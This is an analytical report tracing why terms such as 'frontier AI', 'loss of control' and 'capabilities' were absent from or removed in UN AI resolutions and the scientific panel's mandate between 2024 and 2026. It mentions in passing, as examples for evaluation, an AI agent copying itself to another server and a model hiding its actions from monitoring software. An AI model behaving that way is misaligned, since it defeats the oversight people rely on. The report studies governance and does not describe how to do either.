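The zero draft, Rev 1, Rev 2 and Rev 3 do not contain "frontier AI", "AGI", "loss of control", "superintelligence", "existential" or "catastrophic". The word "control" appears in the zero draft, but in a clause about people's personal data. The co-facilitators removed "early warning" from the Panel's task, but the phrase still appears in later drafts in an unrelated commitment on data for disaster response.

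The final proposal differs from Rev 4 only in the clauses on internet shutdowns and child exploitation. A frontier term in Rev 4's AI section would therefore still be in the adopted Compact, which has none. So the co-facilitators did not strike any of these terms from a circulated draft of the Compact. The wording they struck was about AI safety as a field and the institutions that work on it.

Delegations may still have proposed the terms in private, either before the zero draft or in the closed talks that summer.

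Outsiders had fewer chances to propose anything. According to DNSRF, the UN held open consultations in May and then none until 22 August, when participants read out two-minute statements. Some outsiders did publish detailed edits. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.2 Matrix* (2024) proposed changing "meaningful" participation by stakeholders to "full" participation in the AI section, and adding recognition of work on trustworthy AI by companies, universities and civil society. Neither change uses a frontier term, which is unsurprising because the organisation works mainly on the internet.

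The Millennium Project, another outside group, published its briefing sheet on governing AGI the same year. The sheet was not a proposed edit to the draft text, and it does not prove that anyone suggested the term to the co-facilitators. A search of every submission to the Compact's consultations might show that somebody did, which would matter more if the submission came from a state.

### Resolution 78/265 and the ambassador's speech

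The public record of the negotiations on resolution 78/265 is much thinner. The United States negotiated the text over about three months and then submitted A/78/L.49, the draft that the Assembly adopted in March 2024. That draft and the resolution have the same wording, so comparing them doesn't show what changed during the talks. A useful comparison would need the first American text or a compilation of the changes that delegations wanted.

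The "thousands" of suggestions that American officials described to Defense One may well have included one on frontier models, but that likelihood is not evidence of a particular proposal. The drafters could have struck the frontier terms from a version of this resolution that only delegations saw, or the terms could have any of the three other histories.

The drafters knew the vocabulary, since the resolution built on the Bletchley Declaration and President Biden's executive order. American negotiators may have left out the material on powerful models because they wanted a text that 193 states could accept, or they may have included it at first and given it up in exchange for something else. The single reference to "advanced artificial intelligence systems" in paragraph 6(n) is consistent with both possibilities, since it could be a late addition or what remained of a longer passage.

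Without the missing drafts, the speech that introduced the resolution is only indirect evidence of what was dropped. In it, Ambassador Linda Thomas-Greenfield called AI's challenges "existential", a word that is not in the resolution. The United States may have wanted stronger language and lost it in the talks.

The speech does not support that inference, because Thomas-Greenfield gave it after the negotiations had ended, and an ambassador can choose words for a speech without anyone else's consent. The resolution also addresses her example, AI-generated content, in its passage on the integrity of information. The speech and the resolution may therefore differ more in tone than in subject.

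Vice President Kamala Harris's reference to catastrophic risks that day is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether the United States had proposed such a term. A government might have celebrated the resolution whether it had fought for the term and lost or had never proposed it.

Whatever happened in the American talks, the resulting resolution, 78/265, shaped the Compact. The zero draft came out less than two weeks after the Assembly adopted the resolution, and its principle on AI repeats "safe, secure and trustworthy" and several of the qualities attached to that phrase, such as "reliable" and "explainable". In July the co-facilitators went back to the Assembly's wording. Rev 3 contains the Assembly's full list of eleven life cycle stages, from pre-design to decommissioning, but mentions neither of the AI resolutions that include it, an omission Surasky thought incredible. Agreed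 language was evidently the easiest to use, and by then it included human oversight and the life cycle but none of the frontier terms.

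## Which terms were proposed and dropped from the scientific panel's mandate in 2025

States promised a scientific panel on AI in the Global Digital Compact but left its terms of reference for later. The General Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to lead the talks on those terms, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. The two ambassadors published an outline, the Elements Paper, in February 2025. It does not mention frontier AI, AGI or loss of control, and neither do the operative paragraphs of the zero draft, Revs 2 to 4 or the final resolution.

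The Elements Paper proposed three tasks for the Panel that are familiar to safety researchers: assessing AI capabilities, horizon scanning and giving early warnings. None of the three appears in the adopted mandate.

### The Panel's task at each stage

| Stage (2025) | What the Panel assesses | Speed and foresight | Research and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements Paper, 28 February | "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" | "horizon scanning"; "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies" | "initiate targeted research on capacity-building gaps" |
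| Zero draft, 19 March | "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" | "timely and adaptive outputs that address rapid advancements in the field" | "undertaking analysis"; an annual report "synthesizing key AI research trends" |
| Rev 1, 15 May | "opportunities, risks, and impacts" | "timely and responsive" | "existing research"; "policy-relevant" |
| Rev 2, 4 June | "opportunities, risks, and impacts" | None | "existing research"; "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" |
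| Rev 3, 24 June | As in Rev 2 | None | As in Rev 2, with "evidence-based" restored |
| Rev 4, 17 July | As in Rev 2 | None | As in Rev 3 |
| Rev 5, 1 August | No lasting change | No lasting change | No lasting change |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | "opportunities, risks and impacts" | None | As in Rev 3 |

The row for Rev 1 is based on CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary from a civil society project on digital policy. Rev 5 appears under a file name dated 1 August in the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly on Draft resolution* (2025). Rev 4 and the resolution describe the Panel's task in the same words, so Rev 5, which came between them, made no lasting change to that description.

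### How "capabilities" came and went

The Compact does not ask the Panel to assess capabilities, but the introduction to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) says the Assembly had mandated "impact, risk, opportunity and capability assessments". A few lines later, the paper gives the Compact's wording correctly, without "capability", and then includes capabilities in its own list of subjects. It also cautions that its wording is not necessarily a proposal for the zero draft.

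The word "capabilities" probably came from developing countries. On 19 February, nine days before the Elements Paper, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 (2025) and China and asked for annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps", and for the Panel to map what AI could currently do. The Group listed that mapping under opportunities, together with AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, and its only entry under risks was the "potential risks of emerging systems". In its opening statement in January, the Group of 77 (2025) had said that the Panel should inform states so that they could take advantage of AI's opportunities. The clearest public request for "capabilities" therefore came from governments that wanted to know how AI could help them, not from governments worried about losing control of it.

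The co-facilitators kept the word "capabilities" in the zero draft and apparently removed it in Rev 1. The date is not quite certain, because CADE's account is a summary and could have left the word out. The full text of Rev 2 of the UN General Assembly resolution does not contain the word, so they had removed it by 4 June at the latest. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the main changes between Rev 1 and Rev 2 and does not include this one, which also suggests that the word was removed in Rev 1.

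The Panel still has to consider capabilities when it assesses a risk. To judge the danger of an AI agent copying itself to another server, for example, it must ask whether agents can do so. If "capabilities" had stayed in the mandate, the Panel would also have had to follow what models can do before anyone had linked an ability to a particular harm or benefit. Much safety testing starts this way, as when evaluators measure how long a model can work alone and only afterwards debate what the result means. The Panel may still cover such work, but the mandate does not require it.

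Two other phrases in the zero draft were gone by Rev 2. The first was "model biases", which the Panel was to identify. It was the only reference in the Panel's task to a property of the models. ICC, the business group, had asked what the phrase meant and suggested more general wording about gaps, challenges and solutions. The second was "rapid advancements in the field". Morse and colleagues, the Oxford researchers who proposed a working group on AI capabilities and risks, thought this phrase set the Panel apart from most scientific panels, which deal with slower-moving subjects. They proposed that working groups report every six months and publish extra reports when something urgent came up.

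### A return to the Compact's formula

After these deletions, the Panel's task was close to what leaders had agreed in September 2024. The Compact calls for "impact, risk and opportunity assessments", and the resolution calls for assessments of "opportunities, risks and impacts". The three subjects are the same, but opportunities moved from last to first. In Rev 3 of the UN General Assembly resolution, the co-facilitators restored two other phrases from the Compact, "evidence-based" and "balanced geographic representation".

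The Dialogue's topics changed in a similar way. The zero draft's paragraph on the Dialogue mentions neither human oversight nor "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but CADE's summary of Rev 1 includes both. Both were already agreed language. The co-facilitators seem to have dropped "capabilities" and added these two safety phrases in the same draft.

This makes it less likely that negotiators singled out frontier safety for removal. A simpler explanation is that the first two papers went further than the Compact, and delegations, or the co-facilitators on their behalf, then fell back on wording that every state had accepted. Alternatively, a few states may have objected strongly to "capabilities", and negotiators may have found the Compact's wording a convenient way to resolve the objections. The drafts fit either explanation. The return of "evidence-based" shows that a word the co-facilitators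 had removed could come back if somebody wanted it enough, but "capabilities" did not.

### Horizon scanning and early warnings

The Compact's April 2024 zero draft included "horizon scanning" and "early warning", but its co-facilitators removed both terms by the end of that summer. Costa Rica and Spain brought them back in the Elements Paper, but the zero draft they published nineteen days later used neither term in its operative paragraphs.

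In between, on 14 March, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández held one consultation with member states. In their letter announcing it (2025), they gave each state three minutes to speak and each group of states five, and invited comments on matters the paper did not mention. Governments could have asked then for the Panel to study loss of control. If any did, the zero draft did not include their request.

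In its public reply to the Elements Paper, the Group of 77 (2025) called the paper a good foundation and did not object to early warnings, horizon scanning or capabilities. It "strongly" rejected a committee to select the Panel's members, opposed merging the Dialogue with existing meetings and wanted fellowships or training programmes. It also wanted both bodies to stay focused on sustainable development, which might have counted against a wide-ranging search for future dangers. But the Group promised to send more specific proposals after the meeting, so its speech may not contain everything it asked for.

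The co-facilitators published these two phrases, but only in a paper that preceded the draft resolution. Their removal is therefore weaker evidence of opposition than the removal of "capabilities", which had reached the zero draft.

An early warning has to come out when the danger appears, which may be ten months before the next annual report. The adopted text makes this awkward by describing the Panel's assessments as one annual summary report "including thematic briefs as it deems necessary". On a strict reading, the briefs are part of that report, so the Panel would have to hold back an urgent finding until the report was ready. The briefs were a separate product in CADE's summary of Rev 1, and they still are on the United Nations website, where the Panel "may also prepare thematic briefs on issues of concern". The Panel evidently reads its mandate that way too, since it published its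 September 2026 brief separately. It can therefore issue something very like an early warning, but no state can complain if it doesn't.

### Existing research and tests of AI models

The mandate covers assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research". If the Panel wanted to know whether a new model hides its actions from monitoring software, designing and running its own test and announcing the result as a finding would be new research, which goes beyond the text. But "analysing" is broad enough to let the Panel collect tests that companies, universities and safety institutes had already run, compare the methods, combine the figures and explain why the results differed.

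The Panel has some ways around the limit. The resolution allows it to consult outside experts informally, and "existing" research need not be published, so a safety institute could volunteer unreleased results. A Panel member could also run the test at a university and publish the results there, and the Panel could then discuss the study. That member would have an obvious interest in how the Panel judged the work, and the UN General Assembly requires members to keep disclosing interests that could affect their impartiality.

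None of the earlier versions clearly gave the Panel the power to test models. The Elements Paper let it "initiate targeted research", but only on gaps in capacity-building. The zero draft let it undertake "analysis" and define research areas, which the Panel might have read broadly enough to include its own evaluations. It would still have needed money and computing power. Rev 2 asked the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources", and the resolution kept this wording.

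In February, the Group of 77 accepted that the Panel would synthesise existing research, but also wanted it to be able to commission studies, particularly where knowledge about developing countries was thin. No later draft includes that power. It might have mattered for safety, because it would have let the Panel commission tests without owning a laboratory.

ICC, by contrast, wanted the Panel to do no new research, and in its line edits to the zero draft it asked for tighter wording than "undertaking analysis". By Rev 1, the text referred to existing research, but ICC's edits may not have caused the change. The Panel already had to draw on existing initiatives and research networks under the Compact, and a state may have reached the same view by itself. The edits are stronger evidence that business did not seek to remove "capabilities" or "rapid advancements", since ICC kept both terms in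 its version of the paragraph.

### "Policy-relevant but non-prescriptive"

The Group of 77 asked for "policy-relevant" assessments in February and March, and the term appears in CADE's summary of Rev 1. The co-facilitators added "non-prescriptive" in Rev 2, which CADE describes as a clarification. Together, the two terms closely resemble how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, describes its own reports. The Group had asked for a panel on the IPCC's model, but it did not ask for "non-prescriptive" in its two statements on the Panel's task, and no public statement from the talks identifies who did.

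Under this limit, the Panel can report that a type of safeguard failed in most published tests, or compare what licensing and voluntary testing have achieved, if researchers have studied them. It cannot tell governments to adopt licensing or to stop training large models.

Conditional advice is harder to classify. A sentence such as "states that want to be able to shut down AI agents will need to control access to computing power" does not directly recommend anything, but many readers would take it as a recommendation. Panel members who disagreed about a policy could easily argue over whether such a sentence belonged in the report.

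The term "non-prescriptive" describes the annual summary report. If thematic briefs are part of that report, they must also be non-prescriptive. If they are separate, a member could argue that the limit does not apply to them. The Panel would be unwise to rely on this argument, because a government that disliked a brief full of recommendations could easily claim that the Panel had ignored the spirit of its mandate.

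The Group of 77 wanted the Panel to assess "risks, opportunities, and governance". Governance would have brought the Panel closer to policy, since the group used the term to include gaps in existing rules and areas where countries could cooperate. None of the Elements Paper, the zero draft or the later revisions included governance in the Panel's task. This is an unusual case in which the public record identifies both a proposed term and its sponsor. The Panel can still review research on how well laws work, because a law's failure to reduce a risk is part of the evidence about that risk.

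### The civilian limit

The co-facilitators broadened the civilian-only limit over three drafts of the UN General Assembly resolution. In Rev 2, they described the Compact as a set of commitments for "the non-military domain". In Rev 3, they applied the limit to the resolution itself, using the wording of China's 2024 resolution. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) calls this an "explicit clarification". In Rev 4, they extended the limit to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue", and this wording is in the final text.

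The last step matters most for the Panel because a limit on its activities leaves very little room for argument about what it may study, less than a statement about what the resolution covers. The Panel could not, for instance, publish a brief on autonomous weapons or on a system that selects targets for an army.

The digital rights organisation Global Partners Digital warned in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) that the Rev 2 wording could exclude many "dual-use" systems, which have both civilian and military uses. The adopted text is more restrictive than Rev 2, but it excludes AI only "for military purposes". The Panel could therefore still use a defence laboratory's military-funded paper on a commercial chatbot.

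The published letters and statements do not show which states asked for any of the three steps. The clause was probably not aimed at frontier safety, because both 2024 resolutions on civilian AI already contained a similar limit.

### What delegations asked for in public

Outsiders saw little of the bargaining. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) reports that civil society, universities and industry received two invitations in eight months, for a couple of hours each time. In their letter presenting Rev 2, the co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), wrote that they had used edits from member states and their own "bridging proposals" to settle disagreements, but they did not say which words came from which state. Some of the wording in Rev 2, possibly including "non-prescriptive", may have been the co-facilitators'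 own compromise.

The Group of 77's demands are the easiest to follow through the drafts. In June, according to Global Partners Digital, the Group could not support Rev 2 and wanted the new bodies to do more to help developing countries. Rev 3, issued a week after that report, made several changes in the Group's favour. It expanded the Dialogue's topic "capacity gaps" into a long clause on computing and skills, and added a paragraph giving UN agencies a part in capacity-building. The Group had also said in March that neither body needed a high-level review. Under Rev 2, both "shall be reviewed" in 2027–28, while under Rev 3 the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue their terms of reference.

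The Group of 77 evidently had enough influence to change the draft. If it still wanted "capabilities" in the mandate by June, it seems to have used that influence for other things. The priorities it listed at the adoption meeting support this, with capacity-building first, followed by participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue and the continuity of both bodies (Group of 77, 2025).

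Nominations remained in dispute until the end. Rev 4 dropped the instruction that the Secretary-General give due consideration to member states' nominations, but the resolution restored it. Rahimi-Midani quotes Iran as saying that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", and reports that other countries quietly agreed. Restoring the instruction is consistent with that position and the Group's, but neither statement proves who secured the change.

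The other public statements also reveal little about the missing terms. According to the UN account of the adoption meeting, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of outside groups in the Dialogue. Rahimi-Midani reports that the United States asked for meaningful participation by women and girls, and that China mentioned its proposal for a new international organisation on AI cooperation.

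Six months later, the United States expressed its "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations. This was after the talks had ended, and the United States did not mention capabilities, early warnings or any other deleted phrase in its statement. A government with that view might well have wanted a weaker panel in 2025 and welcomed the term "non-prescriptive", but none of these statements identifies a state that wanted "capabilities" removed.

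Outsiders' published comments on the zero draft don't identify an opponent either. Morse and colleagues put "capabilities" in the name of one of their proposed working groups. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the civil society letter that had called the draft too vague, asks for bodies capable of responding to "the most serious risks posed by AI technologies", but it proposes no frontier safety term. So either someone asked privately for "capabilities" to be removed, or the co-facilitators removed it to shorten the mandate.

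### From a declaration to "common understandings"

The Dialogue's outcome changed more than the Panel's task did, and it matters here because a negotiated outcome would have given states another text in which to name loss of control. The co-facilitators tried six versions:

- In the zero draft, the Dialogue's co-chairs would write a summary, with no negotiated text.
- In Rev 1, they would also hold consultations on a "declaration on AI governance" for the General Assembly to adopt, whenever the Dialogue met in New York.
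- In Rev 2, the review of the Compact would have a "substantive chapter" on AI governance instead.
- In Rev 3, new co-facilitators would lead talks on a separate "Resolution on AI governance" before the review.
- In Rev 4, the co-facilitators of the review would run negotiations on a "declaration reflecting common understandings on priority areas".
- In the resolution, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations "to agree on common understandings" on those areas.

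The co-chairs' summary remained in every version, but it is not a negotiated text. Rev 1's declaration and Rev 3's resolution were the strongest proposals, because the Assembly would have adopted them and later drafters could have reused their wording as agreed language.

CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the idea of a separate resolution was contentious but does not name the states on either side. The Group of 77 had wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations and shared governance frameworks. The civil society letter argued against using the Dialogue to negotiate outcomes on regulation, since other UN bodies were already working on the subject. ICC also preferred exchanging experience to negotiating wording. Business and civil society, which disagreed about much else, therefore both opposed the kind of text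 in which states might have added a frontier safety term.

Rev 4 went to delegations on 17 July. In the covering letter, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) called it the final draft and gave states until 1 p.m. the next day to object. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) identifies the paragraph on the declaration as Rev 4's main substantive change. A Rev 5 dated two weeks later suggests that at least one state objected. The objection was probably to the paragraph on the declaration, since that is where the final text differs most from Rev 4. The published documents do not name an objector.

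The final wording replaces "negotiations" with "consultations" and removes the word "declaration", so the common understandings could take almost any form, such as a page of text or a list of headings. It also drops the plan to let outside groups endorse the result, though the co-chairs must take their contributions into account. States must still "agree" on "priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". Human control of advanced systems could be one of those areas if a government proposes it and the others accept. The second Dialogue is due to meet in New York in 2027, and its co-chairs will pass any common understandings to the review of the Compact, where the Assembly may also reconsider the Panel's terms of reference.

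## Whether the consensus rule explains the missing terms

The public drafts of 2024 and 2025 show that several phrases about AI safety disappeared, but almost never show which state wanted them removed. The consensus rule could explain this even when the objector is unknown. If every state has to accept a text, the text can go no further than the least enthusiastic state will allow. The political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program". If the consensus rule explains the missing terms, texts that states adopt by vote should have stronger and more specific wording, because objectors cannot block them.

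Enough AI texts have now been put to a vote to check whether the consensus rule explains the missing terms. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, seldom adopts all its drafts by consensus. In 2025 it adopted 63 drafts, 49 of them by recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Three of the voted texts concerned military AI, autonomous weapons, and AI in nuclear command systems. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, also voted on a civilian AI text.

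### Five ways a term can drop out

"Consensus" is often shorthand for several different things that happen to wording in a negotiation:

- Drafters copy agreed language. In August 2026 the Assembly adopted a proposal from Tajikistan for an International Day of Safe, Secure and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, as International Diplomat's *Adoption by the United Nations General Assembly of the Resolution* (2026) reports, so a phrase from American policy is now the name of a UN day.
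- Drafters delete a word that a state disputes. "Capabilities" may have left the scientific panel's mandate this way, though no published document names an objector.
- Drafters replace a specific term with a broader one, as when the Compact's planned meeting on AI safety became a dialogue on AI governance.
- Drafters exclude a whole topic with a scope clause, as they did with military uses.
- Drafters replace a commitment with a process. States committed themselves to "robust human oversight" in the Compact, and a year later made it a topic for discussion.

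The veto matters most when terms are deleted or when drafters choose broader ones to avoid an objection. The other causes can operate under any voting rule. Drafters copy earlier text to save work, a scope clause may suit nearly every state, and a majority may want only a meeting. Voting should therefore help keep a disputed term in the text, but do much less for a term nobody has proposed.

Voting also lets a state that dislikes one phrase request a separate vote on that paragraph and, if it loses, still support the rest of the text rather than block all of it. Delegations requested 160 votes on First Committee drafts or parts of them in 2025. The year before, one draft on women and disarmament needed 14 votes, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

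Sponsors who know they will win a vote still have a reason to write cautiously, because a large majority gives a recommendation more authority. When the Netherlands introduced the first draft on military AI in 2024, its representative called for an approach that included as many positions as possible. More than 60 delegations co-sponsored the draft. Some of the pressure toward cautious wording that people attribute to the consensus rule therefore remains when there is no veto.

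### Military AI

The table compares the four most relevant texts. The figures for the Russian draft are from the committee vote, and the others are from the full Assembly.

| Text | For | Against | Wording on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, resolution 79/239 (December 2024) | 159 | 2 | Safeguards that relate to "human judgment and control over the use of force" |
| Military AI, resolution 80/58 (December 2025) | 167 | 5 | As in 79/239 |
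| AI in nuclear command, resolution 80/23 (December 2025) | 118 | 9 | "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems |
| Russian draft on civilian AI (November 2026) | 79 | 57 | None reported |

The Netherlands and South Korea wrote UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024). Its preamble mentions the need for safeguards, including measures on "human judgment and control over the use of force". The word "control" does not appear in the three civilian resolutions, so this contrast seems to support the consensus explanation.

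It is a small one, though. The clause is in the preamble, where it calls for no action, and it concerns a person's decision to use force, not whether engineers could correct or shut down the underlying model. An army might keep an officer in charge of every strike while relying on a system that nobody fully understands.

The Assembly lists four escalation risks: an arms race, miscalculation, a lower "threshold for conflict", and conflicts that escalate. "Miscalculation" is its closest reference to a war that nobody intended. The list would cover two automated systems that respond to each other faster than their operators can follow, but also a general who trusts a bad forecast.

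None of the eleven safety terms counted earlier in the civilian resolutions occurs in resolution 79/239, unless "human judgment and control" counts as "human control". The Assembly did reuse much of the civilian wording. Responsible military AI "includes human-centric, accountable, safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence", the life cycle has the same eleven stages, and one paragraph covers digital divides. States could outvote the two opponents, Russia and North Korea, but still took much of the resolution's vocabulary from texts that had passed by consensus.

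A year later the sponsors had even more freedom. The United States had supported the 2024 text but voted against its successor, UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 (*Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*). Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it. The resolution would still have had a two-thirds majority if fifty of its 167 supporters had voted no, so the sponsors could have proposed a much more demanding text.

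The Dutch representative told the First Committee that "the main new element in the text" was a proposal for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva, according to a United Nations transcript. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes the exchanges, held on 15–17 June 2026, as the first gathering of their kind under UN auspices. The text thus added a process rather than a commitment, and no veto was needed to produce that result. Talks may well have been the sensible next step, since the Assembly had only just collected governments' views on the subject.

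### Nuclear command and autonomous weapons

The text on nuclear weapons supports the consensus explanation much better. Mexico proposed resolution 80/23, which covers AI in the command, control and communications systems that leaders would use to order a nuclear strike. According to the United Nations, the Assembly "demanded", a verb it seldom uses, that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

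Six of the nine countries that have or are believed to have nuclear weapons voted against: France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against, and forty-four states abstained. If adoption had required consensus, any of the six could have blocked the sentence, and it seems very unlikely that all of them would have let it through. So voting can preserve a specific statement about human control that some states oppose.

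Adopting the resolution over the opposition of nuclear-armed states left its supporters with less influence over those states. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, calls the resolution an important step but sees "grave danger" in that opposition and in the votes of some of the nuclear-armed states' allies. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, also argues that the resolution is limited by rivalry and by the divide between states with and without nuclear weapons.

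The sentence is also a weaker precedent than it looks. Because states voted on it, it is not agreed language in the strict sense, and a diplomat who wanted "human control" in a civilian text could not present it as something every state had accepted. The consensus rule may have more effect by keeping a term from spreading to other texts than it has in any single negotiation.

Drafters readily reuse less contentious wording. In the preamble of the nuclear text, the UN General Assembly observes that states are bringing AI into "a broad array of applications in the military domain", a phrase from resolution 79/239. It then adds a concern of its own about "artificial intelligence-driven decision-making" in nuclear command. Drafters evidently combine old phrases with new ones when a sponsor wants to make a particular point.

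Human control came up again a year later, at a conference in the Assembly's building to review the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons under human control, and warned about AI in command systems. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, so they could not block this wording either, but only they could carry it out.

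Autonomous weapons allow a closer comparison, because states discuss them under both rules. In December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6 to encourage work on an international instrument, with China among the seven states abstaining. The detailed talks take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, whose parties decide by consensus. According to SIPRI's *Artificial intelligence and international security*, support has been growing there for banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest.

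Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports nearly the same support in the autumn of 2026. In November Russia nonetheless stalled the attempt to regulate the weapons as a deadline approached, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). The case shows that consensus matters at the UN, because one determined state can hold up a process that more than 160 others want to continue. But it concerns whether negotiations produce rules, and the absence of a term like AGI from a resolution is a different kind of failure.

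### The Russian draft of November 2026

The military resolutions differ from the civilian ones in both subject and procedure, so it is hard to tell which difference affected the wording. The Russian draft is a better test because it deals with civilian AI and states voted on it. The Assembly had also voted in February on the 40 members of the scientific panel, but that vote was about appointments rather than the wording of a text.

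Russia wanted states to review the first yearly cycle of the Panel and the Global Dialogue. Kommersant reports that Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the 13-paragraph draft. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, lists its main subjects as the UN's central coordinating role, technology transfer, cultural and linguistic diversity, digital sovereignty and the digital divide. Parlamentskaya Gazeta, the Russian parliament's newspaper, reports that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar were among those in favour.

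The draft very probably lacks the terms frontier AI, AGI, loss of control and human control, since none of the published accounts of it mentions them. The press could have missed a passing phrase, but a substantive clause on loss of control would have been new in a civilian resolution, and either side would have had reason to bring it up.

Even the draft that the United States voted against in 2026 reused agreed language. Kommersant quotes a line from it on respecting, protecting and promoting human rights at every stage of an AI system's life cycle. Paragraph 5 of resolution 78/265, which the United States had steered through the General Assembly, opens with the same wording.

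Russia also cut its text before the vote. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said negotiators had removed the most problematic provisions, according to RAPSI. Chumakov is an interested party, but he had little to gain by inventing concessions. Other states had complained that the draft created parallel negotiations, quoted selectively from the summary of the Global Dialogue and paid too much attention to open-source technology. Russia didn't need those states' votes, and 57 countries opposed the result anyway. UN negotiators apparently delete disputed wording as much out of habit as because of the veto each state has under consensus.

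The remaining objections had little to do with safety vocabulary. Ireland objected on the European Union's behalf that the text was out of line with a previous commitment and tried to influence a separate digital policy process before states had properly discussed it, EconoTimes reports. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Chumakov instead said some countries objected because they opposed giving priority to developing states and disliked the concern expressed in the draft about a few companies and governments holding most of the technology.

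Britain complained that the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. Chumakov insisted that Moscow had not set out to split the consensus on AI. Both treated agreement as the proper standard for a civilian AI text, although the committee took recorded votes on 12 of its 13 texts that day.

Russian outlets, including Sputnik, report 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing the UN's press release, reports 47. The higher figure is probably correct because it implies that 183 states took part, the same number as in a vote on sand and dust storms that day. A count of 42 would mean that five fewer states took part in the AI vote. EconoTimes also reports 47 abstentions on a trade resolution, so a copying error is possible, but the result of the AI vote is the same either way. The plenary Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026.

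A single draft is weak evidence, and Russia was never a likely sponsor of frontier safety language. Still, the draft shows that voting alone does not bring the terms in. A majority can protect a phrase against objectors only after some government has proposed it. Mexico proposed language on human control of nuclear weapons. No state has publicly proposed language on loss of control of civilian AI, so there is no public case in which a veto could have defeated the term. A private threat to block it could have discouraged a sponsor, and the votes don't rule that out.

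### Is there enough demand?

The simplest rival explanation is that few governments care about the missing terms, though a lack of interest in AI as a whole can no longer be the reason. According to Xinhua, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 raised AI, up from five in 2022 and more than raised climate change or human rights. Low interest could therefore explain more about the 2024 texts, which were drafted soon after most leaders took up AI, than about a text written now.

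The count measures attention, and one sentence in a speech is enough to be included. It does not show how many delegations talked about control. Khalilur Rahman, the Assembly's president, said in summing up the speeches that many leaders recognised AI's potential while pointing out its risks, and that many saw it as a question of governance. Rahman himself advised that governance must be "human-centered, inclusive and attentive to the needs of developing countries" and "prevent a new divide". All of that could come from the resolutions already adopted. Xinhua's summary of the remarks does not mention human control, though a short summary of 194 speeches could easily leave it out.

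Leaders of 20 countries backed a call that month for control of frontier models, and it contains ample material for a draft resolution. Twenty is about a tenth of the UN's membership, but a draft needs only one sponsor, and the military AI resolution began with two. A lack of interested governments would therefore be a poor explanation if the terms remain missing from future texts. It is a better explanation for 2024 and 2025, when no comparable group of governments had published such a request.

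These governments may also expect to lose too much by calling a vote. A resolution on frontier AI that passed despite American opposition would have the same weakness as the nuclear resolution, which passed without the support of most nuclear-armed countries. A sponsor who wants to change behaviour might reasonably prefer a weaker text that Washington and Beijing accept. The consensus rule would then be influencing the sponsor's choices before there was any draft to compare. Only the governments themselves could distinguish this from a lack of demand.

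### Expertise and the division of subjects

Another possibility is that diplomats don't know the field well enough to propose its terms. Many missions to the UN are small, and a diplomat who covers AI may also cover trade and development. In resolution 79/239, the Assembly recognises a need for "enhanced understanding and awareness" of military AI and encourages states to share knowledge. A shortage of experts could easily explain why most delegations leave proposals to others.

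The consensus rule doesn't explain why the well-staffed delegations proposed none of these terms in public. American negotiators knew the vocabulary of the safety summits when they wrote the 2024 resolution. Diplomats can also handle technical language when a sponsor proposes it, as the military resolution does with "bias in datasets or other algorithmic biases". "Loss of control" is easier to understand than that phrase, though it is hard to define.

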